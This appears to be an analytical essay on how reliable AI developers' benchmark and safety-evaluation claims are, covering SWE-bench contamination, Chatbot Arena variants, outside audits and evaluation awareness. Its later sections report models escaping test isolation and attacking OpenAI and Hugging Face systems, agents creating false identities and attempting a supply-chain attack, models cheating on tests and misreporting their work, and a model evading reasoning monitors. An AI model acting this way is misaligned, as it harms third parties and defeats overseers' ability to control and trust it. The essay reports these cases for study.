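Test settings can reverse a comparison even when the metric stays the same. Suppose two models each solve half the tasks in a benchmark on a single attempt, but one always solves the same half while the other has an even chance on every task at each attempt. If a task counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the second model scores nearly 100% and the first still scores 50%. If all ten attempts must succeed, the first model still scores 50%, but the second falls to nearly zero.

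| What counts as success | Consistent model | Erratic model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 50% | 99.9% |
| Ten successes in ten attempts | 50% | 0.1% |

Each row suits some purpose. Someone looking for a mathematical proof can let a model try ten times and keep whichever proof a computer verifies. Someone who wants a model to process invoices needs it to work every time. For a dangerous capability, the second row is usually the relevant one, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. A developer that reports single-attempt results for such a capability gives a correct figure that may be far too reassuring.

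Anthropic's February 2025 announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how test settings can change a score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. With one attempt per task, the model solved 63.7% of the 489 tasks that worked on Anthropic's computers. The same model scored 70.3% when Anthropic let it make several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose the best of the rest. The extra 6.6 points came from more computing power and the selection method. A customer who runs the model once per task should expect a success rate closer to 63.7%.

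The announcement also gave a third score, 62.3%, which counted the 11 tasks that would not run as failures. Outside testers must also decide how to treat such tasks. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has checked work on its own systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model that solved 400 of them would score 82.6%, or 80.0% if the 16 omitted tasks counted as failures. Leaving out tasks that do not run is reasonable, because they provide no information about the model, but a difference of 2.6 points is enough to change the order of the leading models.

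Tools also affect scores. A model working on software needs a scaffold, a program that passes it instructions, lets it open and edit files, and returns the results of its commands. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026 and displays a notice about the change. Without the notice, a reader comparing a model tested in January with one tested in March could credit the second model with a gain that came from the scaffold.

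A developer can make a model look good with generous settings or make a danger look small with restrictive ones, and no single standard setting would solve this. Testing every model with the same scaffold and budget makes scores comparable but may handicap a model designed to work differently. If each developer finds the best settings for its own model, the scores show what the models can do, but they also partly reflect how hard each developer tried. The most informative cards report a score at several budgets, or at least state the resources used, as OpenAI did by giving the time per task for Astra's computer-use result.

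### Choosing among variants

Developers can also choose which version of a model to submit for a test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examines this on Chatbot Arena, where a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into a score that accounts for each opponent's strength. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Cohere, combined several sources of data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

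"The Leaderboard Illusion", a study of Chatbot Arena, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in a single month before it released Llama 4. In the study's simulations, a developer that tested ten variants and kept the best raised its expected score by about 100 points. This is a large advantage, because a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests against the other model. The Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of the variants they dropped, and there was no guarantee that customers could use the version on the leaderboard.

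Access to data was also unequal. Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. To estimate how much the data helped, the researchers trained models on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows how much a developer could gain on the Arena by training for it, but not that any particular company did so or that the models became better at anything else.

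Cohere had a stake in the outcome, as the paper acknowledges. The company competes on the leaderboard, and the study began after its staff noticed that the Arena was showing users one of its models unusually rarely. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It argued that it was not unfair to one developer if another chose to submit more variants, and that the simulation treated real differences in quality between models as luck.

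The last objection is partly right, because part of a winning variant's lead is real. Votes collected after the release would gradually remove the part due to luck, because the developer didn't use those votes to choose the model. But this works only if the developer releases the variant it tested, and it would not reduce the advantage in data. The paper's main proposals were a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time for each provider. Both would let readers judge how much to discount a winning score, regardless of who is right about the simulation.

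### Safety scores that follow general ability

A metric can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general ability. The researchers gave each of dozens of models a capability score based on its results on standard benchmarks, then calculated how strongly the scores on each safety benchmark correlated with capability. For many benchmarks the correlation was strong, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

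The study found that the choice of metric could change the result even within one topic. Calibration, for example, is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, and another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so each has a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, another common metric, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.24 and the second scores 0.09, only because the second gets more answers right.

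A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores closely track ability. A medical assistant that gives fewer false answers because it knows more medicine is safer for patients. The link matters when a developer uses the score as evidence of safety work, or when a reader wants to know whether safety will keep up as models improve. For some hazards, risk rises with ability, since more capable models also know more about weapons.

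The models in the 2024 study are long out of date, and the current cards do not show safety scores rising automatically with ability. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra is less resistant to jailbreaks, and Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure. These tests evidently measure something besides general ability, which is a point in their favor.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

Benchmarks become less informative over time, and the best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, pairs reports of real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects with the code changes that fixed them. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its change passes hidden tests for the bug and doesn't break anything that already worked.

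Some of those tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links this work to OpenAI's safety framework, in which the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. A benchmark that understated this ability could have made a model seem less risky than it was.

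Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

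- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of implementation. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One repair had fixed three separate faults, and the model was told about only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

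The audit covered problems that a model often failed, where bad tests are most likely to turn up, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that always wrote correct code but could not guess the unstated requirements might therefore score no more than about 84%. The best models, at 80.9%, were close to that limit, and the small differences between them meant little. Even without faulty problems, a score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

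A model can exceed the ceiling if it has been exposed to the answers. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, slightly more than the six-month gain.

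To look for train-test overlap more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over as many as 15 turns, varying its approach. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced details of some repairs or problem descriptions that they should not have known. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's description and exact fix when given only the problem's identification number. The method is good at showing that a model has seen a problem, but it does not measure how many points this added to the model's score. The three models also differed in ability, so the results cannot be used to rank the companies by how much test material was in their training data.

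### What a new benchmark gains and loses

Developers have good reasons to replace a benchmark like this. Scores near the ceiling no longer distinguish between models. If the training data includes the answers, continuing to publish scores would mislead readers who assume they measure skill. When the tests are faulty, a model gains more from guessing an unstated function name than from writing sound code.

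A developer could use the same reasons to drop a benchmark on which it was falling behind. In this case, readers don't have to rely only on OpenAI's claims, because it published specific faulty problems and excerpts from the models' answers. Epoch AI, which is not a competing developer, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its search found fewer and milder cases of overlap on that benchmark, and no model that could recite a complete repair. But an 81% on the old benchmark can't be compared directly with a lower score on the new one, so anyone tracking progress in coding needs a new baseline. SWE-bench Pro is also partly public, and it may eventually become unreliable in the same way.

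OpenAI sees more lasting promise in tests whose tasks experts write privately, such as its own GDPval, where trained reviewers grade the work. Private tasks are much less likely to end up in training data, and human graders can accept a good solution that nobody anticipated. But these tests are expensive, and outsiders cannot repeat them, so readers have to trust whoever holds the questions. When the developer both holds and runs the test, readers have to rely on its word about its own model, which is the problem public benchmarks were meant to solve.

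Developers can avoid much of the loss of comparability when they change tests by running a few older models on the new test and reporting the old and new scores side by side for at least one release. If a model scored 80% on the old test and 50% on the new one, readers would know that the next model's 55% on the new test was an improvement. The older models have to run with the same scaffold, number of attempts and computing budget as the new model, or the scores will again reflect changes in the test as well as in the model.

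## How developers' figures compare with outside tests and later events

The most direct check on a developer's score is for someone else to run the same test on the same model. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) looked for such checks by combining public test results from 30 organizations in one database. In June 2026, the database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, leaving about 900 for which a reader could compare results from different parties.

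Most results come from only one source, usually an organization other than the model's developer. OpenAI supplied 27 of the 213 results for its GPT-5 model, and other organizations supplied the rest. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, 95.5% of the 401 models had results only from outside organizations.

Results that came only from the developer were most common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The safety figure is weak evidence of outside checking, because a database of public benchmarks will contain few of the safety tests that developers design themselves. Agentic benchmarks are expensive to run and their results depend heavily on the scaffold, which may be why fewer outsiders repeat them. A second result would also be most useful for these benchmarks, because a different scaffold could change the score.

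### Missing settings and conflicting scores

Repeating a test requires knowing at least the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. In the database, 96.5% of results lacked one or both. For agentic benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues also looked for the plan and the limits of each test, and found neither in any result.

Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 of the pairings. The developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings a reader would need, and the outsiders' contained only 16.6%. Part of this gap may come from the way the database collects results. Outsiders often use standard testing software that records settings automatically, while a developer may describe them in a paragraph of a system card that never reaches the database. Some reasoning models also have no temperature setting for users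 to change.

The study counts two sources as disagreeing if their scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100. It found disagreements in 7.2% of the 900 pairings with more than one party (about 65) and in 51.9% of the 181 cases in which at least two organizations had scores on the same metric (94). Many of the 900 pairings probably have no scores on the same metric, so they cannot contain a disagreement. For example, one organization might report overall accuracy and another only accuracy on the algebra questions. The higher rate is therefore a better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, although 181 cases is a small sample.

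Conflicting scores do not by themselves show which organization is wrong. Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Neither organization developed the model. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different models that the database filed under one name. Three organizations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Different prompts, answer lengths or grading rules could each produce such a gap, and readers cannot identify the cause without knowing the settings.

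Chance can also produce a disagreement on a small benchmark. On a test with 30 questions, two more correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points, enough to cross the threshold. On a large benchmark, a three-point difference between two sources would not cross it, but may be enough to reorder the leading models.

The database is also incomplete. It lists OpenAI as the only source for GPT-5's score on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI published its own result in August 2025. An earlier dispute over the same benchmark shows that explaining a single gap between a developer's score and an outside tester's can take a lot of information.

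### Two disputed scores from 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, on which no earlier model had reached 2%. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested o3 after its release in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. At least three things differed between the tests:

- **Computing budget.** OpenAI's headline figure came from a run with a very generous budget. Its chart also showed a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, for a run with less.
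- **Problems.** Epoch AI used a newer and larger version of the benchmark, with 290 problems. OpenAI had probably used an earlier one with 180.
- **Model.** The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on its own benchmark in December, confirmed that the released model was a different one. An OpenAI employee explained that the company had tuned the release for speed and everyday use.

The 25% was probably an accurate score for a system that customers could not buy. Epoch AI could find the gap because it had the test problems and anyone could use the released model. It could not measure how much each difference contributed to the gap because it had no access to the December version.

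Epoch AI was not fully independent of OpenAI either. OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI disclosed this publicly only when OpenAI announced the o3 score. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems.

Also in April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, then the second highest on the leaderboard. Meta disclosed in the small print that an "experimental chat version" had earned the score. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to appeal to voters, and it tightened its rules. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

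If the customized version really was better at winning votes, further voting would not have closed Meta's gap the way it would close a lead due to luck. The advertised score would have remained just as misleading, because customers were getting a different model.

### A rating that outside tests supported

Outside tests can also support a developer's own assessment. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026 and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for both models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that testers let a model attack.

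Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weakness for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one.

| Model | OpenAI's rating | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
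| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models' results on the range matched the split in OpenAI's ratings, and AISI concluded that the results supported the "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The sample is small, but the result is still strong, because a model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in 12 runs in a row.

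Support from AISI is useful here because AISI sells neither model, whereas a developer could have reasons to overrate or underrate its own. A "Critical" rating commits OpenAI to expensive safeguards, but it also advertises the model as very capable.

A model meets OpenAI's definition of "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The test matches the second part of the definition better, since Zero Energy is close to that ability.

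Evidence on the first ability comes from Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. Its FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite. These results do not contradict OpenAI's rating, because meeting either part of the definition is enough, but the outside evidence is weaker for the first part.

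AISI's result also applies only to narrow conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

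Switching off the safeguards is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it leaves the safeguards untested. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Zero Energy result makes that figure more important but does not verify it. The result also came almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, which was late for anyone deciding whether to trust the September rating. AISI had not yet run other companies' models on the range, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that it expects to.

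### Harms that came to light later

Some harms are missing from a developer's results because the developer had no test for them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

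In its account of the episode, published that May, OpenAI said that the update had scored well on its standard tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and so no sycophancy score to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

OpenAI concluded that the problem arose partly because it had started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like to hear that they are right, so a sycophantic model may score well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch. The update had come with brief release notes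 instead of a new system card, but even a full card would probably have missed the problem, because it could only have reported the tests that OpenAI had run.

In 2026 the most serious surprises came during testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in the company's internal cybersecurity tests, for which it had reduced the models' safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Because this happened during internal testing, Hugging Face could not have learned of the risk from a model card that covers only how a finished product behaves with its users.

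AISI had its own incident between July 25 and 28, 2026. Its technical paper, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, covers 122 attempts by AI agents at two cybersecurity challenges. AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unauthorized action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people and organizations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. The researchers traced all 19 to "a few connected behaviors", so they are not 19 separate discoveries.

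In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge through a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the target relies on. It opened a GitHub account and approached the maintainer of an open-source project. The share of challenges solved would not reveal this, because it measures only whether the model succeeded. Disclosures about behaviour during cybersecurity tests did affect later cards, leading Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk in September.

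### Opposite findings on the same model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI's evidence included the simulation in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior, and the hacking test in which it never attacked anything outside the permitted target. But in a new evaluation published on September 28, AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

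Both findings can be correct. Suppose that on the same set of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol receives 100 flags, two of them for supply-chain attacks, while Astra receives 50, five of them for supply-chain attacks. Astra would then misbehave half as often overall but more than twice as often in this way. OpenAI's simulation used coding tasks from its own staff, which may rarely give a model a reason to attempt such an attack.

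OpenAI had added a warning about other settings to the card after the launch, and AISI's result supports that warning. A company that wants a coding assistant for routine work can reasonably give more weight to OpenAI's simulation, while one that plans to test its network's security by having Astra attack it should give more weight to AISI's result.

### What outsiders disclose about their own tests

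An outside tester can choose questions that the developer did not think of or would rather not ask, and has less reason to prefer a flattering answer. But readers cannot judge how independent a test was without knowing the terms under which the tester worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined how well 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 explained their context. It scored each report on nine items, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

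METR, Apollo Research and AISI wrote seven of the reports, and developers wrote the other 13. Readers can compare the two groups using the published scores.

| Item | Average for 7 outside reports | Average for 13 developers' reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits of the test | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Review of the work and ways to correct it | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Who the testers were | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Access to the model, computing power and time | 0.4 | 0.3 |
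| How the testers were chosen and paid | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The outside testers were more open about the limits of their tests, but none of their seven reports described how the testers were selected or paid. Three of the developers' reports earned a point on this item, mostly for describing the contracts of people whose performance was compared with the model's. Readers of all 20 reports therefore learned almost nothing about whether the testers had a reason to please the developer. None of the reports explained what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

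These scores measure reporting and not the quality of the tests, and the reports are now old. METR's note on the terms of its work on Mythos 5.2 contains the kind of information the earlier reports lacked. Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card", a checklist that would make reporting this information routine. Developers could include the card as a section of a system card instead of publishing another document. Its contents would still be hard to check, and filling it in would take time that small evaluation teams may not have.

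### Access, time, payment and publication

Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, and that cooperation is usually voluntary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that companies usually grant this access through individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. The developer can then substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

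Testing time is becoming a tighter constraint as models take on longer tasks. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. Twelve runs at the median length of 15.4 hours total about 185 hours, roughly twice the four-day test period, so AISI must have run several at once. Two consecutive runs of GPT-6 Astra, at its median of 42.6 hours, would have nearly filled four days. Some people Staufer and colleagues interviewed described a conflict between careful evaluation and companies' wish to release models quickly.

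A limited computing budget has a similar effect. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on earlier ranges, it allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. A model that fails within the budget might therefore succeed with a larger one.

Outside testers also make mistakes, as the setup error in Zero Energy and the incident in July show. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can raise a score without any gain in the skill the test is meant to measure, so outside testers' figures need the same scrutiny as developers' figures.

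Brundage and colleagues want to replace individual arrangements with regular audits, in which experts would check a company's safety claims using confidential information. The audits would cover the whole company, including how it uses models internally and protects them from theft. This would bring incidents like the one involving Hugging Face within their scope. The proposal defines four levels of assurance:

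- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system.
- **Level 2** requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. The proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

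By this standard, even today's best outside assessments cannot rule out deception by the developer. They can still make it harder, because the developer would have to mislead experts who can ask follow-up questions.

Under the proposal, auditors would also have to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a job in the industry, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor may look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess. Companies could correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions. The public might see only a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report.

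Several of the proposal's many authors work for organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, that test or certify AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. To keep auditing from becoming a formality, the proposal recommends a body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

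### Whether the tested model is the released one

Outside tests are less useful if the developer releases a different model from the one tested. That was part of the problem with o3 and most of the problem with Llama 4, and AISI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra also comes from a pre-release version. Small updates can change results too. A newer version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, completed AISI's Cooling Tower range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

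Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. Someone then has to notice the change. For public benchmarks, a tester can repeat a few tests on the released model and report whether the scores match, as Epoch AI in effect did with o3. This does not work for tests that need the safeguards off, because the public version has them on. The developer would have to give the tester access again after the release, or let an auditor confirm from inside the company that customers are getting the version the tester examined.

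## Whether the reported evidence supports the safety conclusions

Even if every number in a system card is correct and customers get exactly the model that the developer tested, the developer still has to argue from those numbers to the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. Cards seldom set this argument out in full. For biological weapons, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The tests measure the abilities that someone would need from the model to cause serious harm.
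2. The testers drew out the model's full ability, an effort known as elicitation.
3. The model behaves in tests as it would in use.
4. The results fall below a threshold, and a model below that threshold adds little to the real danger.
5. If the model is above a threshold, safeguards keep its dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

Developers rely on different premises for different dangers. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons (CB-1) but not able to substitute for scarce experts in developing new ones (CB-2). Its conclusion about new weapons relies on the first four premises, while its conclusion about known weapons depends on the safeguards, because it no longer claims that the model lacks the ability to help with them. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity and released it anyway,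 so its conclusion there also depends on safeguards.

A safety argument that needs several uncertain premises to be true is usually weaker than any one of them. If an argument needs four premises, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 66%. If any premise is false, the argument no longer supports the developer's conclusion that the model is safe, although the model may still be safe.

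### Whether the tests measure the danger

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biology tests. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The best of the common question sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In ProtocolQA, another common set, a model must find errors that the test's designers inserted into published procedures. Ho and Berg doubted its relevance because an attacker could look up the correct version.

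A low score on a public biology benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is hard to interpret. By mid-2025, models had matched or outperformed human experts on most of these benchmarks, so the results could no longer rule out danger, and they could not show how much there was.

People who doubt that chatbots can help amateurs build biological weapons point to obstacles that no written test covers, such as manual laboratory skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg thought these objections had some merit but might be overstated. Virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

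In Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5.2, participants used the model to write research reports, which is closer to real work than answering multiple-choice questions. But the participants worked on viruses that infect bacteria, or on rare-earth elements, and nobody built anything. The conclusion about weapons depends on the model making the same mistakes in weapons work. That is plausible, because the faults Anthropic found were general. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and says it is also poorly calibrated about which technical details matter.

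The gap between the evidence and the safety conclusions is smaller in cybersecurity than in biology. A tester can let a model attack a realistic network and see whether it gets in, as AISI did with the Astra models. The equivalent test for biology would require people to make a pathogen with the model's help, which nobody can do responsibly.

### Whether the testers drew out the model's full ability

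A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post by the creator of the website AI Lab Watch, collects cases where they apparently did not. In one case, Meta concluded from its cybersecurity tests that a model had no dangerous abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests using better methods to draw out the model's abilities, performance on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's results were not good evidence of that.

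Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. On part of RE-Bench, another set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one model and 0.24 for its successor, but METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the older model. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why. The post that gives these examples describes them as cherry-picked, so they show how far elicitation can fall short but not how often.

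The 2026 cards have similar weaknesses. Anthropic reported that teams in the Mythos 5.2 trial had significant operational problems, which it attributed to specific products and tool use, not necessarily to the model's ability. A determined group with months to work could fix many such problems. If the problems lowered the feasibility scores, those scores partly measure the software around the model.

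A test may also understate what a model can do if its budget is too small. In an automated test of RNA sequence design, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. A weapons programme with enough funding to be a concern at the CB-2 level could spend thousands of times as much. Repeating the test with ten and a hundred times the budget would show whether the score had levelled off, and Anthropic could report the scores in one chart in the model card without revealing anything about the sequences.

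### Whether the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model may infer this from cues such as an oddly tidy scenario or a question in the style of a known benchmark. The inference may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal workings.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. Doing this makes a model look more capable than it is. In a dangerous-capability test, a model might do badly on purpose, and in an alignment test it might behave well because it suspects someone is watching.

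The possibility that a model can recognize tests weakens the evidence from good behaviour, even if the model never fails one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. A sound model passes a certain test 99% of the time, and a faulty one that cannot recognize tests passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is faulty falls to about 2%. But if a faulty model would recognize the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.6%.

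Anthropic's measure of internal awareness also covers suspicions that a model does not mention. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and an AI judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts that scored at least 6, the level at which awareness affected a particular choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema. Under the company's published principles, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being observed, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Without an estimate of how much awareness changes behaviour, readers cannot tell how far the model falls short of this.

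Rising awareness of being tested can also create a false trend. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it takes 35% of an audit's transcripts to be tests, the audit will find misbehaviour in 6.9% of them. If a later version with the same two rates takes 43% to be tests, the figure falls to 6.1%. The new version would appear to have improved by about a tenth, although it would behave no better in real use.

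A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be much larger. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

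The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice chose the wording that seemed most likely to reveal a difference and calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 in runs without the added line, so some of its improvement may be real, although it could have suspected a test in those runs too. On a broader set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. At first peralice took some of the cheating flags for grading errors because the model's account of its work sounded honest, but then found that the code used different numbers from those in the account.

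*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching, and that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without human constraints. This seems too strong, since peralice learned something from a single added line. But a line like that can only make a model more confident that it is in a test, and it is much harder to convince a suspicious model that nobody is watching. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes this other way of checking models less reliable.

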